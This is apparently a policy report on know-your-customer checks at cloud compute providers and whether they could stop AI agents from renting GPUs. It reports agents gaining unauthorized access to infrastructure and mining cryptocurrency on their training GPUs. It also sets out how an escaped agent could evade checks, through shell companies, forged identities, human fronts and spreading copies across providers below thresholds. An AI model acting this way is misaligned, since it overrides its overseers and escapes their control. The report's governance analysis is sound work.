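# Know-Your-Customer Rules and Other Barriers to AI Agents Acquiring GPUs and Cloud Compute

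## How compute is obtained, and why identity checks matter for AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are before serving them, and to monitor them afterwards. Banks have long followed such rules, and in the 2020s researchers and governments began to apply the same idea to compute, meaning the processing power and hardware that AI models need. They were first concerned about foreign militaries renting chips they could not lawfully buy, and companies building dangerous new models out of public view. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as opening an account or making a payment, raise a different concern. An agent can act only while a computer runs its underlying model, so an agent that could obtain computers on its own could keep itself running, or start copies of itself, without anyone's permission. Most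 of the computers it could use belong to companies that rent them out, and these companies can ask customers to identify themselves.

### Training a model and running one

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by passing an enormous amount of text, split into fragments called tokens, through the model. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce new tokens, one after another, from input text. An agent needs only inference if it can access a model that someone else has trained. Open-weight models make this easy because anyone can download their parameters.

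Figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can be used to estimate how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run an agent on it. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process any one token. Each active parameter requires about two floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which computation is counted), so one token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula in *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a training step takes three times as much compute as running the model over the same text, which puts the whole run near 10²⁵ FLOP, excluding the attention mechanism and the later stages of training. An agent that reads and writes ten million tokens a day uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP daily, so it would need about 27,000 years to use as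 much compute as the training run did.

An agent might also need to fine-tune a finished model, which means adapting it to a new purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. Heavy inference can take far more, because it can substitute for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP which, with ten thousand times the inference, might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. For the agent above, ten thousand times the inference would be 10²² FLOP a day, which would occupy on the order of a hundred data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run). The claim that running a model needs little compute therefore holds for an agent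 doing ordinary work, but less well for one that relies on very heavy inference.

Memory tends to run out before processing power does. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parameters of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model take up about 145 GiB and those of its successor 475 GiB. Long tasks need additional working memory, and models of this size commonly need several GPUs, which the paper gives as the reason many people use open-weight models only through commercial services. The researchers' software keeps part of the model in ordinary computer memory and either fetches the pieces it needs or computes them on the main processor. On the hardware they tested, it ran 1.9 to 15.5 times faster than earlier similar systems. Engineers are reducing the GPU memory a given model needs, but models are also getting bigger.

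Inference still uses a lot of compute in total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one to four between training and inference compute. The inference share is spread across many small users, and an agent renting a few GPUs would look like one of them.

### The routes to compute, and who sees the buyer

The usual way to obtain compute is to rent it from a cloud company. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the company supplies processors, storage and networks, and customers run their own software. The company has each customer's account name and means of payment, and it meters their usage. As Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, it bills by the hour and so knows how much compute each customer uses, and it also knows what type of cluster the customer ordered and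 how the GPUs connect. It can restrict or shut off access at any stage, which *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* lists as one advantage of rented compute as a point of control. The company has a much harder time seeing what the compute is used for. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

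Renting through a reseller or a marketplace puts one or more companies between the owner of the chips and the person who uses them. IREN, which came to AI from bitcoin mining, runs clusters of Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain*. IREN's customer is therefore Microsoft, and IREN does not know the people Microsoft serves from those clusters. Marketplaces can spread the chips more widely. *The Rise of OpenClaw and the AI Agent Economy*, marketing material from a marketplace called Aethir, claims nearly 440,000 GPU "containers" at more than 200 locations in 94 countries. In such arrangements, whether anyone knows who the end user is depends on the last company in the chain. The companies' records are also not automatically combined. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies incompleteness as the main weakness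 of providers' billing data, since each provider holds only its own and none of it covers hardware on a customer's premises.

The seller of data-center chips may learn a good deal about the buyer at the time of sale, but afterward cannot measure how the chips are used or shut them off. Egan and Heim point out that a country that exports chips can neither take them back nor control what the buyer does with them. Sales of consumer GPUs, the graphics cards that shops sell for gaming, leave even less of a record, usually no more than a retail payment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern inference, treats models that run on such hardware as a gap, because measures that depend on a commercial provider don't cover them.

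People can also run an agent without obtaining compute, by paying a company for the output of a model it runs on its own hardware. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the default way to deploy a capable agent. The vendor logs every call to the model against an account, as do companies that host open-weight models. An agent trying to escape anyone's control would have reason to avoid this route, since the vendor can close the account. Most people who misuse agents have used it anyway, because the vendors have the best models.

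### What KYC consists of

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC as verifying the identity and intent of clients before giving them access to sensitive services, and traces the practice to efforts to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks do much more than the quick passport check that people often mean by the term, and Egan and Heim set out the duties that US law places on them.

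A bank first identifies a customer by collecting the customer's claims about itself, such as a name, an address and an official number. It then verifies those claims against a source the customer does not control, such as a government register. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify and verify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces these duties, has defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The bank then rates the customer's risk and examines high-risk customers more closely. It monitors the account for as long as it is open and reports suspicious activity to the government.

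Each step catches problems that the previous one misses. Verification catches a false name, but not a real shell company, which has little or no business of its own and can hide its beneficial owner. Monitoring catches customers who seemed honest at the start, whether or not they were.

These rules have had mixed results in banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and customers became more evasive at the same time. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones. This practice, called structuring, is now itself a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

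### Authorized agents, fraudsters' agents and agents that no one directs

Discussions of KYC for agents tend to run together three situations in which an identity check has quite different work to do.

Suppose a company tells its agent to rent eight GPUs for the weekend. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization that the agent acts for and that is responsible for it. The provider has no reason to refuse this customer, but it does need some information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registration scheme for agents, lists what a business does not know when a customer's agent contacts it: who the customer is, whether the customer authorized the agent, how far that authority extends, and whether this is still the same agent that the customer set up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, notes that KYC frameworks assume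 a human account holder, and that it is unclear who the "customer" is when an agent controls the account and transacts independently. Know Your Agent (KYA) schemes try to resolve this, and they succeed when the right principal is billed and held responsible. The version in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) covers the legal person behind the agent, what the agent can do, what it may spend, what evidence links its actions to an instruction, and who can stop it.

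A fraudster's agent also has a human behind it, but one who lies about who they are or what they want. KYC was developed to deal with such people. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives two recent examples of malicious operators, though neither was seeking GPUs: a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. In both cases, the model's work passed through a vendor and left a record tied to an account. Whether that record leads to a person depends on how well the account owner's identity was checked. A good check can make fraud harder, exclude people on sanctions lists and give investigators a lead, but it will not reliably stop someone with a convincing borrowed identity.

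An agent that no one directs has no principal to name in an identity check. It may have escaped its developer, or it may be doing something nobody asked for. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classifies such behavior and judges that AI systems have already hacked other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement, while full escape remains hypothetical. An escaped agent would be at a disadvantage to a human fraudster in one respect, because it has no face or passport. It would have to forge an identity, use a company to conceal itself, or persuade a human to act on its behalf.

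That is a real obstacle to an agent that tries to become a customer, but the known incidents did not involve buying anything. In 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in a testing environment and gained unauthorized access to parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described the targets as unrelated to the agents' assignment. The developers of an experimental agent named ROME found it mining cryptocurrency without permission, and Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes the hardware it used as its own training GPUs. In both cases known organizations were already running the agents, and an identity check on those organizations would have found nothing wrong. An agent with a verified principal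 keeps its credentials when it stops following instructions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects the next step to be a break-in, which customer checks do not cover. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* quotes his warning that rogue agents will try to take over a "neocloud", a smaller cloud company that specializes in GPUs, to run more copies of themselves.

### Footnote 22

Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI system could itself be a customer early in the literature on KYC for compute. They argued in October 2023 that compute is a useful place to identify the entities at the forefront of AI development, and added in footnote 22 that these entities could include AI agents themselves. They imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute, for instance to replicate, and called for measures "to ensure that such entities accessing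 compute are legitimate legal entities".

The footnote proposes this test without elaborating. An AI system fails it when buying in its own name, however well it writes or pays, because it is not a legal person. But a shell company is a legal person and passes, even if an AI agent is hidden behind it. To keep such an agent out, the provider also has to identify the company's beneficial owner and confirm that the owner is a living human who knows about the purchase.

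The footnote also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme expressly excludes inference and applies only to customers who use as much compute as it takes to train a model like GPT-4. A self-copying agent needs inference, and the one in the arithmetic above would use far less compute than that. To catch it, providers would have to check small customers as well as large ones. Ansari explains that this is a different job because training customers are large, identifiable and committed to long runs, whereas inference arrives as a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

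### The other barriers

AI agents face barriers other than identity checks. The most obvious is money, because providers bill by the hour and an agent needs an income, honest or not, to keep running. Payment systems add their own checks, so an agent may have to satisfy a bank before it can deal with a cloud company. Capable chips are scarce and expensive, and Zheng and colleagues note that rising memory prices make it more expensive to hold a whole model on GPUs. Electricity limits anyone who wants to build a data center, since a grid connection now takes three to five years to obtain, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, but it hardly affects those who rent. Running a large model on borrowed or mismatched hardware takes technical skill, though this barrier weakens as agents get better at engineering. An agent that has obtained compute can still be detected by how it uses it, as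 ROME was when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged its traffic.

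## Proposals for customer checks at compute providers

Egan and Heim designed their customer checks with large AI developers in mind. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most capable models, and to stop organizations on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, from renting chips they could not lawfully buy. Other AI researchers and Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers, had already called for similar checks. Apart from one footnote, Egan and Heim did not discuss whether the checks would also keep an AI agent from renting a server, but their proposal is detailed enough to work out the answer.

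### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim define the threshold as a total number of floating-point operations. Providers can track this total without looking at a customer's data by multiplying the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the speed of the chip. They suggest starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold in October 2023. Government and industry would review it regularly. They might lower it as developers learned to get the same results from less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with the risks.

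A customer that expects to cross the threshold would have to identify itself first. A company would provide its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, governing documents, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, the provider would collect a full name with any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would check these details against government registries in the US and abroad, and ask for an outline of what the compute is for. If the customer sublets the compute, the provider would look into that arrangement too. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy for honest firms, which will have given their banks much the same documents. Their list covers companies and makes no provision for an individual with a credit card, presumably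 because individuals don't train models like GPT-4.

Some customers do not know in advance how much compute they will use, so the provider would track their running total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold before passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers need either far less than the threshold or far more. Anyone who wants thousands of GPUs also has to negotiate with a sales team, and by then the provider may well have run its own checks to make sure it will be paid. After the initial check, the provider would watch for contracts that outgrow the stated project and for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as apparent training by a customer who said it would only run a finished model.

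The provider would report to the government any customer who fits a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested criteria concern sanctions and geography: being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, having owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, using internet addresses in such a country, or sending and receiving large amounts of data there. The other two are requesting much more compute than leading models need and having capital from an unclear source. Only the criterion about capital seems likely to flag a company controlled by an AI agent, because such a company could be registered in the US, use a US internet address, place a modest order and meet none of the other criteria.

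A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules, and penalize providers who deliberately ignored them. Egan and Heim think the government could also investigate some customers directly, because so few would qualify. They see this as a partial answer to shell companies, along with a US rule, due to take effect in January 2024, that required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. A provider's ownership check is only as reliable as the registers it uses, so this part of the scheme depends on a rule that the Commerce Department does not control.

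### What they took from banking

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the rules for banks, which took reporting seriously only after the Bank of Boston was penalized in 1985. They conclude that a regulator of compute providers should show early that it is willing to impose serious penalties, while coaching firms that are trying to comply. They also suggest paying whistleblowers. In December 2022, Congress had increased the rewards for tips about money laundering.

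Egan and Heim also expect structuring, as happens in banking, because a public compute threshold would give developers a reason to split a large project into smaller ones. Banking rules are also expensive to follow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, and they put the 2024 federal budget for FinCEN, the Treasury unit that enforces the rules, at $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. Private firms bear nearly all the cost of a system like this, which is a good reason to keep the number of customers it covers small.

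The analogy with banking is imperfect, and some of the differences favor compute. A bank has often already sent the money by the time it reports a suspicious transfer, whereas a compute provider delivers its service hour by hour and can stop. There are also far fewer large compute providers than banks. But banks have had decades to build institutions that compute providers lack, including an international body that sets standards and a network of 166 national financial intelligence units. The Bank of Boston episode also shows only that penalties produce reports. Finding out whether those reports reduce crime requires studies of outcomes in finance.

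### Securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing

Compute providers could do more than check identities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles they could play in regulating AI. The paper again concentrates on the largest AI developers.

Securing means protecting customers' models and data with guards, access controls, firewalls and up-to-date software. Heim and colleagues judge that a good provider, working with a careful customer, can keep out opportunistic attackers but probably not a well-funded team of experts such as a state hacking group. They had in mind thieves who want to copy a valuable model, but an agent that breaks into a data center to run copies of itself would face the same defenses. Securing is the only one of the four roles that addresses an intruder who never becomes a customer.

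Record keeping means storing information about customers and their usage so that investigators can later connect an incident to a person. Providers already do this for billing and fraud prevention, and the authors call it highly feasible.

Verifying takes more active work, because the provider has to test the customer's claims. It can check the customer's identity, the type of computation, the amount, or details such as which model is running. The paper considers identity checks feasible for large customers if the process is rigorous enough, but warns that customers can fake much of the account information that providers now collect. For customers with the resources to deceive a provider, it points to the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Providers would not go that far for a customer renting a server for a few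 days.

Providers can estimate the type of computation from signals such as power draw and network traffic. In one set of experiments, researchers used data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and because a 5% error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A more basic limitation is that these methods can separate training from inference but may not identify an escaped agent, since it and an agent that obeys its owner would both be doing inference, quite possibly with the same model.

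Enforcing means restricting or ending a customer's access. The paper's example is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, the case Egan and Heim raised in their footnote about agents. The paper's table of technical feasibility rates closing an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. But the table lists acting against a particular model because it is behaving dangerously as "currently not possible" unless the provider can see the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore shut down a worm-like agent at once if a victim, a developer or another provider identified the account, but it could not be expected to find the account by itself.

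These checks work poorly when the provider and the customer are the same company. Many of the largest AI developers own data centers or have close financial ties to a provider, and Heim and colleagues note that both sides then have a reason to collude. They propose outside inspections and whistleblower schemes for these cases. The gap matters especially for rogue agents because an agent may already be running inside its developer's own systems, as ROME was when it began mining cryptocurrency.

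### Two hundred years to the threshold

Egan and Heim don't say how much compute GPT-4 took to train. A common outside estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center GPU when they wrote, can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations per second in a number format widely used for training, and a well-run job might sustain 40% of that. Renting one server with eight of these GPUs therefore gives a customer

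8 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 10²³ FLOP in a year. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives 200 years. The 50% warning would arrive after a century, and the 80% warning 60 years later.

A server like this could hold DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. Its GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, and the model's parameters take up about 145 GiB, which leaves plenty of room for working memory. The calculation also assumes that the server is kept busy around the clock, whereas inference for a single agent would involve far fewer operations.

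Many copies of an agent could cross the threshold within a year if they rented 200 such servers, or 1,600 GPUs, from one provider. But by then the provider would probably have noticed them for other reasons. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment sent to the Commerce Department two months after Heim and Egan's paper, says that a customer who wants more than 512 AI chips usually has to negotiate with the provider. A customer with 512 H100s would need about three years to reach the threshold, so the commercial practice of 2023 was stricter for agents than the proposed rule.

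The threshold also serves its original purpose less well now. DeepSeek's larger V4 model took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a customer who trained a similar model on rented chips today might get the 50% warning and never have to show identification. Egan and Heim expected efficiency to improve, so they wanted regular reviews. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as researchers have estimated, the equivalent threshold three years later would be 27 times lower, at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The eight-GPU server would still take more than seven years to reach it.

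### What a lower threshold would cost

Heim and Egan use a price of $5 per GPU-hour, which can convert any compute threshold into a dollar cost. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Prices vary and newer chips are faster, so the figures are only a rough guide to scale. The top row is the threshold in the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which Heim and Egan supported.

| Threshold (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost at $5 per GPU-hour | Time for one eight-GPU server |
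|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | $350 million | 1,000 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $70 million | 200 years |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $3.5 million | 10 years |
| 10²³ | 70,000 | $350,000 | 1 year |
| 10²² | 7,000 | $35,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10²¹ | 700 | $3,500 | 4 days |

A provider could identify the customer behind a single server within about a month only if the threshold were lowered to around 10²² FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the one Egan and Heim proposed. It would then be checking everyone who spends about $35,000 on GPUs. That is close to the scale of bank reporting rules, which require US banks to report cash transactions at $10,000, enough to rent the server for about ten days.

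Egan and Heim do not estimate in either paper how many customers rent at these lower levels, but lower thresholds would clearly cover smaller customers. When they wrote, fewer than a dozen organizations were training models at the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each could afford a compliance department. Customers who spend $35,000 include start-ups, university groups and small businesses that fine-tune a model for their own use. Egan and Heim oppose a threshold low enough to capture all AI models, arguing that it would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful.

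Extending checks to small customers also makes privacy harder to protect. Heim and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the use of information about individuals more than information about companies. A scheme that covers a dozen large corporations can mostly rely on company information. One that reaches small customers would collect individuals' home addresses and passport numbers, which could be exposed in a breach. A US rule proposed in 2024 would have gone further, requiring providers to verify every foreign customer regardless of usage. Heim and colleagues note the criticism that this would do little against cyber threats, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive, and they decline to defend the rule. They also worry that new duties could keep small providers out of the market, which would strengthen the largest ones.

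Heim and Egan propose a less intrusive way to monitor small customers. Twice a year, providers would tell the government how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. These reports would cost little and would not identify customers, but they might show that Chinese developers had begun to rent many small clusters. They could not reveal an AI agent renting a few servers, because that would barely change the regional totals.

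Egan and Heim's more promising idea, which they mention only briefly, is a tiered system with light checks on all customers who rent infrastructure and a full investigation only of those above the threshold. A light check might establish only that a real person or company is responsible for the account. It wouldn't stop a good forgery, but it would require an agent that wants one server to show that someone is responsible for its account, which the main scheme never does.

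### Structuring, and whether providers could detect it

Developers can divide their work to stay below a threshold, as bank customers divided their deposits. Egan and Heim leave it mainly to providers to notice when one customer is posing as several. To detect customers who spread their work over several providers, they suggest that the providers compare records. US antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, so they recommend official guidance and private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two firms find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

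Heim and colleagues think that the economics of training would also deter structuring. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were set just above the compute used to train current frontier models, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and there may not be that many with enough capacity.

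*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out a method for catching developers who try to hide a large training run. It covers three ways of hiding one. A developer could train the model in stages, moving the partly trained model to a different account or provider each time. It could run many parts of the training at once in different places and have them exchange updates. Or it could disguise the work, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like inference.

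The method depends on five assumptions. First, fewer than ten providers can handle the training of a leading model. Second, these providers can record the amount and speed of computation and the traffic between machines. Third, they know who their customers are. Fourth, they share information about large jobs with each other or with a central authority. Fifth, the developer is in a hurry, because a model that takes more than about 18 months to train is likely to be out of date when it is finished.

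In the first of the method's two steps, the provider compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because a job may be only part of a larger one. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

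In the second step, software examines every period in which a customer's suspicious jobs ran. It adds up the operations of consecutive jobs, and of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a certain amount of data, then checks combinations of the two. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the customer is due for inspection.

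Seferis and Fist argue for the method by reasoning through cases, and they did not test it on real or simulated workloads. Their best argument is that a developer can disguise a training run by adding fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training requires, so a run that exceeds the limits will still exceed them. Splitting a run into stages doesn't help either, because the stages add up. Running the parts in parallel could avoid detection only if they hardly needed to communicate. Researchers have trained small models, with up to a billion parameters, on four separate servers while cutting communication about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave detectable traffic when the model is very large, but they accept that training with almost no communication would evade the method.

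They are relaxed about false alarms because, they argue, only a few companies train at this scale. This may be optimistic, because exceeding any one limit makes a job suspicious. Two rented servers with a fast connection might exceed the connection-speed limit, and many ordinary customers rent such pairs. The totals in the second step would clear most of these customers, but only after the provider had added them to the list.

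A bigger problem is that the software examines one customer at a time. If a developer rents through six shell companies, the provider sees six customers with smaller totals, unless it already knows they have the same owner. The provider therefore needs working identity checks to detect structuring. In Egan and Heim's scheme, however, the checks begin only near the threshold, and a developer who is structuring keeps every account below it. The provider would be trying to match accounts using unverified information. The two proposals work together only if smaller customers also go through some kind of identity check, which is another argument for the tiered version.

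The method would do almost nothing to detect or deter an agent renting compute, and it was never claimed to. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three years takes about 2,700 H100s running continuously, and an agent on one eight-GPU server uses 0.3% of that. The server would take ten years to exceed the lower limit of 10²⁴. It has no traffic to other servers in the cluster, so the software would correctly classify it as "non-training". The economic deterrent to splitting work among providers also disappears. Parts of a training run have to exchange data constantly, but Heim and Egan observe that separate instances of a finished model can easily run in different data centers. Twenty copies of an agent could therefore rent from twenty providers without losing performance. They would also have more providers to choose from, since a firm far too small to train a leading model can still rent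 out a server.

### The Cato Institute's objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is skeptical of KYC rules for AI. It breaks the case for them into eight premises and argues that most fail. The premises include that some class of transactions carries a special risk, that no milder remedy would work, that companies can recognize the risky transactions, and that detection will lead to enforcement that benefits the public. Cato's example is an AI company that must question business customers about their cybersecurity work. This concerns access to models more than chip rental, but much of the argument would apply to both.

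According to the institute, nobody can clearly define risky cyber work. A tester hired by a rural hospital and a ransomware gang member might enter the same prompt to map a network. If asked why, the honest customer will explain and the criminal will lie, so the check would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". A company that faces penalties for missing a criminal will report every doubtful case. Anyone who stole its records would learn which firms were investigating which weaknesses, and researchers who knew their questions were being cataloged might stop asking them or move to models that no American company can monitor. The institute would first try heavier penalties for cybercrime, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices, which it says the government has not properly tested as alternatives.

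The institute's main evidence comes from banking. Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut the number of currency reports by at least 30%, found in 2001 that the volume was again getting in the way of law enforcement, and ordered another review in 2020. The institute considers all these efforts failures. It cites one year in which compliance cost $59 billion and firms filed 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That is about 100,000 reports and $215 million for each investigation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the IRS is only one of the agencies that use the reports, and the spending also covers checks that may deter criminals without producing a report. Even so, the system would look cheap only if these figures were wrong by a very large factor.

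Egan and Heim had already answered the cost objection for compute. Financial KYC affects every customer, they wrote, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects very few, each of whom is spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Several other objections are also weaker for rented chips. Chip-hours set a clear threshold, unlike "cyber-related activity." The provider doesn't need to record prompts or clients' weaknesses, so a thief would have less to steal. The provider can also cut off a customer whom no American court could reach, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on prosecutors. The institute accepts KYC where an AI company gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. Egan and Heim's scheme would similarly cover a few important customers who each deserve a close look.

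This reply is convincing for large training runs but much weaker for agents. Lowering the threshold to a single server would again mean checking large numbers of ordinary customers, resolving doubtful cases and storing personal data. Evasion would also be easy. The institute notes that users could spread their tasks across accounts and providers, or run open-weight models on their own hardware, and that this would be cheaper and harder to spot than splitting bank deposits. That seems right for small-scale inference.

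A light check could still avoid part of the criticism if the provider asked only who is responsible for an account, not what it is for. Candor matters most when customers state their purpose, since lying takes no effort and the provider can rarely disprove the answer. Faking an identity is harder because the name has to match a document, a register or a bank account. An agent that nobody directs also lacks the personal papers or company that a human fraudster can start from, so it has to rely on a forger, a stolen record or a person willing to lend a name.

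## What the law requires

American cloud companies must not serve customers on sanctions lists, but no federal law requires them to identify ordinary customers. Even the light check that Egan and Heim mentioned is therefore left to company policy. In 2024 the US government proposed identity checks on all foreign cloud customers, but did not finish the rule. In November 2026 it put a narrower rule into force under export law, aimed at Chinese companies that rent large numbers of chips outside China. India and China require even the smallest cloud customers to identify themselves.

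### The unfinished rule on foreign customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them to attack American targets and moved on before investigators could trace them. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. Providers would have to record at least the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. The order covered free trials and set no minimum amount of compute. A hacker can do a lot of damage from one small server, so a threshold like Egan and Heim's would have defeated the order's purpose.

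President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, also required Commerce to make providers report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce settled on a definition, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). The order also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

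Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the first order's deadline. Each provider would have to write a "customer identification program" much like a bank's. It would first establish whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If any were not, the provider would collect the details listed in the first order and verify them, using documents or other evidence, until it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer and owners were. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify its program to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers would need programs of their own, and an American provider would have to drop a reseller that did not run one.

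This proposal would have been the first American rule to apply to an agent renting a single server, but only if the agent appeared to be foreign. It defined a customer as an individual or an organization, so an agent that applied in its own name could not have completed the form truthfully. An agent that used a Delaware company with a supposedly American owner would only have had to convince the provider that the customer was American. The difficulty of doing so would have depended on how carefully each provider checked that claim, and a provider that wanted the business had little reason to be strict.

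Commerce also proposed exempting providers from the identity checks if it approved their programs for detecting and deterring abuse of their servers. This exemption could have mattered more for agents than the rule itself, because a provider that watches for malware, scanning of other people's networks and unauthorized mining has some chance of noticing a misbehaving agent, whoever's name is on the account. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME this way.

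The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, opposed the proposal mainly on privacy grounds. The i2Coalition, which represents web hosts and other internet infrastructure companies, objected to the burden on its members and to the disadvantage they would face against foreign competitors. The privacy objection is strong because the proposal covered even the smallest accounts. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule meant for foreigners would have required Americans to answer questions too. Some of the foreign customers would have been journalists or dissidents who rent a server abroad because they don't want their names on record at home. The competitive objection is also plausible, at least for small customers, who can rent an equivalent server in another country within minutes. Commerce could have met both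 objections by exempting small accounts, but the rule would then have missed most of the hackers that the 2021 order targeted.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which included the instruction to collect reports on training, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce can still finalize the identity checks it proposed. It had neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal by mid-2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since.

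### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations require a license to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries. Since October 2022 they have covered the sale of advanced AI chips to China. But someone who rents a GPU over a network never takes possession of it. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that supplying computing capacity in this way fell outside the regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law-firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (Legal 500, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology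 to the user".

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as companies there built data centers to supply computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

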